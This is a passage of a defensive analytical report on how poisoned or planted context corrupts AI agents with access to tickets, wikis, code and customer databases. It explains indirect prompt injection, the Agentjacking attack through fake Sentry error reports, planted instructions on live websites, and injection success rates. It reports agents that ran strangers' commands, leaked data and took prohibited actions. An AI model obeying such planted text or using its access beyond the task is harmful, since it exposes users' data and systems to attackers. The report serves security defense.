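# Blast radius of poisoned context in AI agents connected to business systems

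## What poisoned context and blast radius mean

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads results, chooses an action and calls a tool until a task is done. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that searches tickets, fetches a web page or updates a customer record. Companies connect agents to ticket queues, code repositories, wikis and customer databases so that a complaint or bug report can be answered without a person copying text between systems. The text an agent reads in these systems influences its actions, which in turn change the systems.

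Poisoned context is false, outdated or planted content that reaches an agent and can change its actions. It may get there by accident or because someone wants the agent to misbehave. The blast radius is everything the agent could disclose, change or destroy once one such input has corrupted its behavior.

### The agent loop

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes this loop in the company's coding agent. A program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends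 the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

The context is all the text the model is given when it chooses its next action. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence the agent read in round two is still there in round forty, when the model is deciding whether to overwrite a file. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may still contain a false statement from the original.

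OpenAI's interface gives each item in the prompt a role, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant. These labels help stop a web page from giving the model orders, but they do not enforce anything. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing language models with databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database executes it. A query format that keeps the command separate from the data prevents this, because the database engine can never run the data as a command. A language model has no such format. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far, whether they came from the company's instructions, a customer's ticket or a stranger's web page.

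Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether several models assign roles to text according to its labels. They trained small classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role it was assigning to each piece of text. Style had more influence than the label. Text that sounded like a user's request mostly registered as one, even when it was labeled as tool output.

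*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) makes the same point theoretically. A model turns each token into a vector, and the word "write" gets the same vector whether the company or an outsider typed it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the best possible guess at a vector's source is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV measures how far apart the two distributions of vectors lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The error is therefore zero only when the distributions don't overlap. The raw word vectors do overlap, because trusted and untrusted text share vocabulary. For the deeper layers, where surrounding text has altered each vector, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap, so that step is weaker than the title suggests. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee of perfect separation,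 so a model could still tell the two apart nearly every time.

Researchers keep trying to restore the missing distinction between instructions and data. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), for instance, describes wrapping every instruction and every piece of data in typed blocks and training the model to act only on explicit calls that name a block. David C thinks training and marking in general make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out. Pant and colleagues exempt designs that enforce the separation by construction. For example, a model can process trusted and untrusted text in separate pipelines, or its attention mechanism can block untrusted text from the computations that control its actions. A program outside the model can also decide whether a tool call goes ahead, and it can consult provenance labels, which record where data came from and who may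 see it.

### Planted instructions and plain errors

Poisoned context comes in two forms. In the first, someone writes instructions into content that the agent will later read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In David C's example, a job applicant might hide text in a CV that tells a screening model to approve it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this attack as indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications they had built on GPT-4.

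A trustworthy connection to a source doesn't make the text that comes through it trustworthy. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an audited GitHub connector that loads a poisoned README file (the introductory page of a code repository) straight into the model's context. The file passes malware checks because it contains sentences rather than malware.

The second form needs no attacker. Amazon attributed part of one recent website incident to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) relayed Financial Times reporting that an internal document had at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer run of incidents, but that this reference was gone before the meeting the document was meant for. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.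 Even by Amazon's account, an old page that nobody had tampered with contributed to an operational failure. In that case a person decided whether to act on the advice, but an agent with write access can act on it directly.

The testing framework *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) treats this as a separate failure type, "misleading context vulnerability". The agent accepts a stale record, a partial summary or an assumed approval, then submits or publishes something without making an available check. Later feedback can do the same damage as an old record. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), agents that had completed work correctly received a message falsely blaming it for a later problem. The message named no fix, so the agents chose any changes themselves. They still damaged correct work, more often when they had just finished it than when saved evidence supported it. Even agents that recognized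 the evidence sometimes acted against it.

The two forms call for different defenses. A filter that detects text resembling commands will not catch an outdated price list. But only an attacker will deliberately target the most valuable thing the agent can reach.

### The confused deputy

Planted text matters because the agent can do things the text's author cannot. Computer security had a name for this, the confused deputy problem, long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at the timesharing company Tymshare. The operators gave the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite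 the billing data because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

Nobody had broken into the system. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the operators who had installed it, and had no way to keep them apart. He proposed joining a file's name to the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a token that both identified the output file and carried the user's permission to write to it, and the user had no such token for the billing file.

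An agent is in the same position as the compiler. A stranger who files a support ticket has no access to the customer database, but the agent that reads the ticket does, and the database receives only a valid request from the agent. For this reason, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) classify prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They add that a connected system such as an email inbox is both something the agent needs permission to read and a place where hostile text arrives.

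The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, gives a procurement example. An attacker compromises a minor tool in a purchasing agent's workflow, inherits the agent's broad access, and alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under the agent's identity.

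Hardy could fix his compiler because a programmer could make it specify which authority it was using for each file. David C doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model, which he calls "inherently confusable". The model would have to separate what influences its actions by author, but it receives everything in one stream. He advises treating the impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

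### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the best-known test for whether an agent is in danger. The agent fails if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then plant text that makes the agent fetch the data and send it out. Even loading an image from the attacker's server can send the data, because the image's address can contain the stolen text.

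Support desks easily meet the test. Willison discusses an attack that the security company Cato demonstrated on a connector from Atlassian, a workplace software company. An outsider files a ticket containing planted instructions. When an employee later asks an AI tool to process the ticket, the tool follows those instructions with the employee's internal privileges. It then posts the data it retrieved as a reply on the ticket, where the outsider can read it. Willison recommended blocking replies an attacker could see unless a person confirms them first.

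The trifecta was designed to describe data theft. Tampering and deletion require fewer conditions. An agent that reads untrusted content and can write to a database can wreck that database without reading any secrets or sending anything outside the company. In Cato's scenario, the planted text could also alter data inside the company, which blocking public replies would not prevent. The trifecta also doesn't cover plain errors, such as an outdated wiki page, because no outsider is trying to obtain data.

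*Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article by McKerchar for the security company Sophos, summarizes a later rule, the Agents Rule of Two. It allows an agent at most two of three things: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems, and changing state externally. The rule also covers tampering because it replaces "communicating" in the earlier test with "changing state". Both tests still give only a yes or a no, so they don't distinguish between an agent that can reach ten records and one that can reach ten million.

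### Chance and loss

The danger has two parts, the chance that an input corrupts the agent and the loss if it does. Anthropic divides the risk of its own deployments this way and calls the second part the theoretical blast radius. It reports that better training and safeguards have lowered the chance while the possible damage has kept growing. Anthropic now routinely gives its model enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

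The chance that a model follows malicious instructions depends heavily on where the text comes from. On one benchmark of planted instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a model it has since replaced, followed them in about 0.1% of single attempts and in 5 to 6% of cases after an attacker had made 100 adaptive attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt as the employee's own request, and Claude carried out the theft it called for in 24 of 25 runs. The second case is a direct injection delivered through a person, and a single failure rate for the model would not describe both cases.

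So the calculation has to go source by source, a source being any place the agent reads from:

Expected loss = Σ (pₛ × Lₛ), summed over every source s

Here pₛ is the chance, over a fixed period such as a year, that content from source s corrupts the agent, and Lₛ is the average loss when that happens. A source with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 million loss adds $10,000 a year to the expected loss. For errors that happen several times a year, pₛ is instead the expected number of times they happen in the period.

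The formula has two weaknesses. First, it can double count. If the same customer file could leak through a poisoned ticket or a poisoned web page, the sum counts both leaks in full, although the second would probably cost much less than the first. The total is therefore best read as an upper estimate. Second, an average doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A 50% chance of losing $20,000 also averages $10,000, but a company that would not survive a $1 million loss should not treat the two sources as equal. The estimate should therefore include the largest plausible loss as well as the average.

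Risk is the chance of an incident multiplied by the loss it causes, and an agent's permissions limit only the loss. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance therefore slightly overstates their role in claiming that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk". The chance depends mostly on who can write to the agent's sources and how the model handles what it finds there. For planted text, the estimated loss should be close to the maximum the permissions allow, because the attacker chooses the target. A plain error usually causes much less loss.

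McKerchar recommends that security teams "assume breach" of the model, which means setting every pₛ to 1 and working to reduce the losses. This advice has merit because the chances are the hardest numbers in the formula to measure, and they change over time. McKerchar cites a Google study that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026. But he also describes the most widely cited attacks as research demonstrations, and a team that treats every source as hostile will spend as much on a wiki that only its staff can edit as on a ticket queue that anyone can write to.

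### The support agent

The rest of this report illustrates these quantities with a software company that runs an agent to answer customer support tickets. The company and its numbers are invented.

| System | What the agent reads | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket queue | All tickets, which anyone can file | Replies to tickets |
| Code repositories | 40 private repositories | Pull requests (proposed code changes) |
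| Internal wiki | Wiki pages | Wiki pages |
| Customer database | 50,000 customer records | Customer records |
| Web | Public pages | Nothing listed |

In an ordinary run, the agent reads a ticket, searches the wiki for the relevant policy, opens the customer's record, and perhaps checks the code to see whether the complaint describes a real bug. It then replies and, if necessary, corrects the record.

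This agent meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta because it holds private data, reads text from strangers, and writes replies that the person who filed the ticket can see. The number of leak paths is the number of private sources multiplied by the number of channels an outsider can see. The agent is also a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because the person who filed the ticket has no rights over the customer database but the agent can rewrite it.

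The agent's permissions are the same whatever it has just read, but the expected loss depends on the source. An attacker who plants a ticket can target the 50,000 records and try again with different wording. A wiki page might still describe a service plan that the company withdrew last year. An agent that relies on the page would move customers who complain about their bills onto that plan. No attacker is involved and no data leaves the company, but each of these tickets damages one more record until somebody notices.

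## Listing what the agent reads, who can write there, and how often planted text works

The expected-loss formula requires a value of pₛ for every source the agent reads. For planted text, pₛ depends on how often someone puts such text where the agent will find it and on the injection success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the planted instruction. Before estimating either number, a company needs a list of the agent's sources and the people who can write to each one.

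### The source inventory

The inventory has one row per source. Each row records who can write to the source, who reviews the text before the agent reads it, how old the text may be, and which fields reach the model.

People can write to a source without having a login to it. A customer who emails the support address writes to the ticket queue, and a customer who edits a profile page writes to the customer database. Programs can also write to a source. If a program copies chat messages into a wiki, everyone in the chat can write to the wiki.

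Review often covers only part of a source. A software team may have a second developer check every code change, but nobody checks the comments posted on it. Review also protects the agent only if it happens before the agent reads the text. If a moderator deletes abusive tickets each evening, the agent may already have answered one at noon.

How far back an agent can search affects its exposure to planted text as well as to outdated documents. If it can search five years of old tickets, an attacker's ticket remains available for five years unless somebody deletes it.

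The list of fields takes the most work because what an employee sees on screen can differ from what the agent receives. A help-desk screen might show a ticket's subject and body, while the tool also returns the sender's display name and the text of any attachment. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found that about 70% of the planted instructions they collected were in parts of a web page's data that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata, so an employee checking the page would not see them. Saving each tool's raw output over a few ordinary runs and reading that is safer than relying on the screen.

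The tools need their own rows. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that attackers can plant instructions in the tools an assistant uses as well as in its data. The model reads a written description of what each tool does, and whoever maintains the tool can change that description.

Sorting these sources into internal and external shows where each system runs and who can log in, but not who wrote the text. Many companies would trust the internal ones, but a ticket system behind the company login may consist mostly of text from strangers. In a public code repository, anyone with an account can write the title of an issue (a bug report or request), and the Clinejection attack on the coding tool Cline began with one. *Every Step Was Authorized* (2026), an article by the security vendor Propelex, extends the warning to monitoring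 dashboards, customer records and support inboxes.

A workable rule is to trust each field only as much as the least trusted person who can write to it. The rule is more useful for individual fields than for whole systems, where it would make nearly everything untrusted. For example, a stranger writes a ticket's subject line, but the ticket software sets the ticket's number and arrival time.

### Agentjacking

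One wrong entry in such an inventory is enough to allow an attack. In June 2026 the security company Tenet demonstrated this with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites send reports to Sentry using a public key in the page's code, where any visitor can find it. The key lets its holder submit reports but not read them, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish.

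In Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), researchers used such keys to submit fake reports, formatting part of each to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. Developers had connected their coding agents to Sentry through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. When a developer asked the agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent fetched the fake report and ran the command in it on the developer's machine, with the developer's rights.

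Tenet calls the technique Agentjacking. The agent read an error report and used the developer's permission to run programs. According to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*, Tenet's test program looked for credentials and checked the size of configuration files, then sent a short, limited description of what was exposed to Tenet's server. A malicious program could have taken cloud keys and gained access to private code.

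The correct entry for who can write to Sentry is "anyone who has visited our website," though a developer would naturally write "our own applications." HEAL Security lists most parts of an error report as sender-controlled, including the message, tags, user details and stack trace (the list of program steps that led to the error).

*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the agents ran the command even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a text's style influences a model more than its label does. Firewalls and monitoring software missed the attack because every step used access that someone had granted.

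Three numbers from this research circulate widely, and they are easy to misread.

Tenet searched websites and public code and found 2,388 organizations with a usable public key, 71 of them among the million most popular sites. The attack also requires an agent connected to Sentry, and the count does not show how many organizations had one. Tenet counts an organization as exposed even if its developers read their error reports themselves, but that organization is safe from this attack. If a tenth of the 2,388 had connected an agent, the attack would threaten about 240.

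The figure of more than 100 executions is better evidence of danger, although accounts differ on what it counts. Tenet wrote that more than 100 agents acted on its fake errors in controlled testing. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reported assistants at more than 100 organizations, a count that may differ from Tenet's because one organization can run several agents. Propelex says the organizations consented, which neither Hackread nor Muncaster mentions. The figure shows that agents in real working environments ran a stranger's command, but it doesn't count thefts or criminal attacks, because in every case the agent ran Tenet's harmless test program.

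The 85% is Tenet's success rate across popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It applies only after a developer has connected Sentry and asked the agent to deal with the errors, and the agent has fetched the fake error. It therefore doesn't measure the share of organizations an attacker could enter or the yearly chance of an incident. Muncaster and HEAL Security both give the percentage without the number of attempts. If Tenet succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval would be 64% to 95%. With 85 of 100, it would be 77% to 91%.

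Propelex attributes the other 15%, where the attack failed, to agents that stopped to ask for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. If that is right, the failures reflect how people had configured their agents and are weak evidence about whether the models could recognize planted text.

Sentry responded by filtering out one specific string from Tenet's test and, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, called the general problem "technically not defensible." That position has some merit, because Sentry's public key is meant to let anyone's browser send a report. That leaves the companies that connect agents to Sentry to decide what those agents may do with the reports.

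Tenet also has a commercial interest in the subject. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the company's launch on June 17, eight days after the date on Tenet's report. Coker (2026) reports in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* that Tenet announced a related technique in August and said half of Fortune 500 companies were vulnerable to it. That figure, too, could count either companies whose agents read the fake reports or every company that would accept one.

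### Planted instructions on live websites

Tenet wrote its own attack, but several teams searched the public web in 2026 for instructions that other people had already planted. Khodayari and colleagues did the most detailed count. They took 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and searched them for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, because many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

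Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions, on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Cases from two search engines that index internet-connected servers raised the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites).

In the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote about 81% of the instructions. Outside contributors, such as people posting job advertisements, wrote 18%, and 2% were in comments and similar user posts. An agent that trusted a site's own pages and distrusted only its comment section would therefore miss most of the instructions.

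Khodayari and colleagues also sorted the texts by aim. Some texts had several aims, so the categories overlap.

| What the text tries to do | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
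| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

Most of these texts target programs that collect web pages in bulk, and many are defensive. Only 13 tried to extract information, and 157 of the disruptive ones contained commands, such as deleting a database. These rarer texts matter more to a company with a support agent. Khodayari and colleagues identified customer-support agents as the main target of both kinds and noted that these agents often have access to user data and internal systems.

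Google also scanned Common Crawl and found a similar mix of pranks, attempts to win recommendations, and instructions for AI systems to stay away. It found only a small number of attempts at data theft, and those were crude. The 32% rise in malicious attempts that McKerchar cites comes from this scan. Google published no absolute counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

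Some attempts are more determined. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a page advertising fraudulent "military glasses" that contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed ad checker. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organized tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. People copying text they saw elsewhere would also explain the repetition. In the count by Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases.

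Both Common Crawl scans probably missed the better attacks because they started by searching for known phrases, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. Tenet's fake repair advice, for example, would probably not have matched. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, including most social media and nearly every business system an agent is likely to read.

Khodayari and colleagues tested the texts by asking 13 models to summarize web pages containing them, in 5,200 trials. When models received the page as plain text, they followed the planted text in up to 8% of trials, and smaller models did so most often. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. Converting a page to plain text removes clues that help the model recognize an instruction as out of place, so the inventory should record which converter the agent uses alongside the list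 of fields.

### How often planted text works

Published success rates run from about one in a thousand to more than nine in ten. They come from very different tests.

| Test | Task | Planted text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | A benchmark of planted instructions | One attempt | About 0.1% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | The same benchmark | 100 attempts, adapted along the way | 5 to 6% |
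| Khodayari and colleagues | Summarizing web pages | Text from live websites | 0.2 to 8% |
| Tenet Security | Fixing software errors | Written to imitate Sentry's advice | 85% |
| Zhang and colleagues, planning first | Office and cloud tasks with several tools | Written by a model to fit the setting | 79.05% |
| Zhang and colleagues, deciding step by step | The same tasks | The same texts | 90.55% |

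Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report the highest rates in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*. They connected agents to ten working services with 122 tools, covering email, files, databases and cloud servers. A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious ones, then reworded each malicious request to give it a plausible reason. The researchers tested each ordinary request with five randomly chosen malicious ones, inserted one at a time, for a total of 500 attacks on each model in each agent design.

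In the step-by-step design, known as ReAct, the agent chooses each action after reading the latest result, while in the other design it writes a complete plan before starting. Planning first lowered the attack success rate by 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 19 for GPT-5 and 9 for Qwen3-Max, but raised it by 2 points for DeepSeek-V3.

With step-by-step agents, rates varied little by model, from 85.8% for DeepSeek-V3 to 94.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Four models are too few to establish that, and Anthropic's low figures for a capable model count against it as a general rule. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. Zhang and colleagues added no defenses around the models, so their averages describe an unprotected agent.

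Success rates also varied with the kind of harm. Attacks that quietly altered a workspace, for instance by mislabeling unfinished tasks, had the highest success rate in most tests. Models were more likely to request confirmation before an action that looked irreversible, such as deleting data. This is a concern for a support agent that updates customer records, because a false change to a record looks like its ordinary work.

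The wording of the planted text probably explains much of the gap between 8% and 90%. Most planted text on live websites is a blunt order to do something unrelated to the page, while Tenet and Zhang et al. both used text that fit the agent's task. The tasks also differed, and a model that is only summarizing a page has less reason to act on planted text than an agent asked to fix something.

Anthropic's two benchmark rows differ in how much effort the attacker makes. An attacker who sees an attempt fail can reword the text and try again. Zhang and colleagues used fixed texts, so their rates leave out the extra successes an attacker could get by revising failed attempts.

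A ranking of models from one benchmark may not carry over to another. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ranked 12 models on four safety benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10, where 1 is full agreement and four random rankings average 0.25. But the benchmarks covered three different risks, including willingness to carry out harmful requests, so some disagreement was likely. The result is a reason not to rely on a general safety score when choosing a model for a support desk, but it does not show that tests of planted instructions contradict each other.

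A company therefore has to test its own agent, with its own tools and with planted text that resembles its own tickets. Confirming a low success rate takes many trials. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the company can be 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 1%. After only 20 attempts, all failures, that upper limit would be about 14%.

### Repeated attempts

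A low rate per attempt offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. An attacker needs only 69 attempts for an even chance.

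| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8% | 57% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Here n is the number of times the agent reads planted text. A planted ticket that the agent opens once counts as one attempt, while a planted wiki page that it opens in 100 runs counts as 100, even though the attacker wrote only one page.

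But those 100 readings are not independent. Suppose a model always follows 1% of planted texts and never follows the rest. A randomly chosen text then has a 1% chance of working, whether the model reads it once or 100 times, while the formula gives 63% for 100 readings.

Differences between agents have a similar effect. Suppose half of all agents follow planted text 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 1%, but 100 attempts against one randomly chosen agent have only a 43% chance of at least one success. Agentjacking may be an extreme case. Under the formula, an 85% success rate rises to 98% after two attempts. But if every failure came from an agent set to ask for confirmation, the agent would ask again on the second attempt, and the rate would stay near 85% unless a developer approved the command.

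If an attacker learns from failures, each new attempt is more likely to work than the last, so a formula based on the first attempt gives too low a chance of success. A defender who notices the early attempts and blocks the sender lowers that chance again.

These effects are hard to separate in Anthropic's figures. At exactly 0.1% per attempt, the formula gives a 9.5% chance of success within 100 attempts, but Anthropic reported 5 to 6%. The gap might exist because the attack never works in some test cases. Rounding might also explain it, because a true rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1% and give 5.8%. When a company can test 100 adapted attempts directly, that result is better than an extrapolation from the single-attempt rate.

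### The support agent's source list

The invented software company can now fill in the inventory for its support agent.

| Source | Who can write | Who reviews before the agent reads | Oldest text | Fields that reach the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket queue | Anyone with an email address | Nobody | 5 years | Subject, body, sender's name, attachment text |
| Code repositories | 60 developers, plus the authors of outside code the company has copied in | A second developer checks code, but nobody checks issues or comments | 9 years | Code, README files, issue titles, comments |
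| Internal wiki | 300 employees and the agent | Nobody | 7 years | Page text and comments |
| Customer database | Support staff, the agent, and customers through their profile page | Nobody | 10 years | Name, service plan, billing history, notes |
| Web | Anyone | Nobody | No limit | Page text, including text a browser hides |
| Tool descriptions | The tools' vendors | IT staff, at installation only | Last update | The whole description |

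The list shows, as the agent's permissions did not, that strangers can write to the customer database, which looks like the company's most trustworthy source. Customers type in their own names, so anyone who opens a trial account can put a sentence in the name field, and the agent will read it whenever it opens that record.

Next, the company estimates how many pieces of planted text the agent will read from each source in a year. It assumes that each piece has a 1% chance of working, independent of the others.

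| Source | Planted texts read per year | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket queue | 100 | 63% |
| Customer database | 10 | 10% |
| Code repositories | 1 | 1% |
| Internal wiki | 1 | 1% |
| Web pages the agent finds itself | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| Tool descriptions | 0.1 | 0.1% |

The web figure comes from the survey by Khodayari and colleagues. The agent opens about 20,000 public pages a year, so at eight planted pages per million it would open 0.16 planted pages a year. This estimate applies only to pages the agent finds by searching. When the agent opens a link in a ticket, the stranger who filed the ticket has chosen the page, so the company counts it as an attempt through the ticket queue.

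The other counts are guesses about how hard someone will try. The 100 tickets stand for one persistent attacker who rewords the text each time and can keep trying because filing a ticket is free. The success rate is just as uncertain. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance that at least one ticket works drops from 63% to 10%, and at 10% per attempt it is nearly certain. The ticket queue stays at the top of the list in either case, so the company can decide where to start before settling on a rate.

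The wiki's 1% covers only planted text. For the outdated page about the withdrawn service plan, the company needs to know how many billing complaints the agent handles before someone corrects the page.

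## Tracing how a bad input becomes a wrong action

A planted or outdated text causes harm only if the agent reads it, treats it as a fact or an instruction, and acts on it, and the connected software allows the action. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the run can still end correctly.

### One outdated page in one run

Suppose a customer of the invented software company files a ticket about a high bill. The agent reads the ticket, searches the wiki for the pricing policy, and finds a page that still lists Saver, a $20 plan the company withdrew last year. The page isn't marked as outdated, so the agent treats Saver as a current offer. It plans to move the customer to Saver and credit the difference for this month.

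The agent then copies the plan's code and price into a database update. The database accepts the update because some long-standing customers still have the plan. The agent opens the record to check its work, sees that the customer is on Saver, and writes a reply confirming the new price.

That last check shows only that the database stored what the agent sent, so it can't expose the mistake. An employee who reviews the ticket later will find a wiki page, a customer record and a reply that all agree. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls this "history error accumulation", where later steps reuse an early mistake, such as a wrong ID or a missing filter, as if it were correct and produce a consistent but wrong result.

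*TRAP* (2026) describes four stages of a related failure, in which an agent receives a tool result that belongs to a different task. The result reaches the agent, the agent produces a wrong action, the surrounding software accepts the action, and the external system ends up in a wrong state. These stages also help with estimates because each has its own probability. Say the support agent handles 20 billing complaints a day, finds the old page in half of them, and acts on it in 80% of those. If the database accepts every update, the page damages 8 records a day (20 × 0.5 × 0.8), or 240 in the 30 days before an employee corrects it. If the database blocked updates that gave new customers a withdrawn plan, the page would damage no records, although the agent would still make the same mistake.

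Contrary evidence later in the run may not help either. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fed agents false values and false success messages across 1,191 runs of simulated retail and airline support tasks. In one kind of fault, the software dropped a change to a flight reservation but reported success. The agent could discover this by reopening the reservation.

In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and also saw valid evidence against it. In 17 of these runs, the evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected fact. In the other 27, it arrived afterward, when the agent might already have told the customer that the flight had changed. These counts don't give a correction rate, because they leave out runs in which the evidence prevented the mistake.

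### Wrong actions and wrong values

Poisoned context can corrupt the choice of action or the values inside a legitimate action. A planted ticket could make the support agent open another customer's record and post that person's billing history in its reply. An honest complaint would give the agent no reason to open that record, so this is action corruption. The Saver page causes value corruption. Changing the customer's plan was a reasonable response to the complaint, but the plan code and price were wrong.

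The theft and the wrong plan need different checks. Limiting the agent to the record of the customer who filed the ticket would prevent the theft but not the wrong plan. Catching the wrong plan requires comparing it with a current price list. Attackers can also corrupt values, for example by planting a false refund amount. Zhang and colleagues found that quiet alterations succeeded most often, which suggests that such attacks would often succeed.

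*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured the effect of a single wrong value on agents using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. After an agent wrote its first tool call, the test software replaced one argument with a valid but wrong one, such as a different patient's ID or a date 180 days away. The agent could recover only by noticing that the result was about the wrong patient or day and making the correct call.

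Across 1,085 pairs of runs, each with the same task and model, the wrong value raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. The starting rate was high partly because the setup didn't tell the models the exact names of the tools' parameters, so many calls failed for reasons unrelated to the wrong value. When the corrupted call ran without errors, the increase was 44.7 percentage points instead of 22. The larger increase is probably closer to what would happen in a well-built business system, although Gurram treats it as descriptive because the runs were selected by how they turned out.

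A panel of three language models judged the same pairs and found an increase of only 2.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The judges compared each answer with a reference that described the task but didn't give the correct value. A second model reviewing a company's agent would also lack the correct value if it saw only the ticket and the reply.

A finished task is also poor evidence that a run was safe. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of model and agent software on 328 office tasks with hostile content planted in them. In 4,461 of the 6,560 runs, the agent attempted or completed a prohibited action. It also delivered the requested work in 4,344 of those unsafe runs, or 97%. The support agent could answer a complaint properly and leak a stranger's billing history in the same run.

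### Where planted text sits in a run

An agent may finish its task before it reaches a planted instruction. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested how much this matters in 20 scenarios, each with a normal sequence of three tool calls. The scenarios covered five kinds of attack: stealing calendar data, stealing files, redirecting email, raising permissions and deleting data.

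Rashidi put the planted text in the output of one tool at a time, from the first position to the fifth, and ran every scenario once at each position. An attack counted as successful if the agent used the attacker's chosen target, such as an email address, in a consequential tool call. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded 60% of the time at the first position, 20% at the second, 10% at the third and 0% at the fourth and fifth.

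| Position of planted text | Never reached it | Reached it and didn't obey | Obeyed | Obeyed, among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 2 | 6 | 12 | 12 of 18 |
| Second tool | 13 | 3 | 4 | 4 of 7 |
| Third tool | 13 | 5 | 2 | 2 of 7 |
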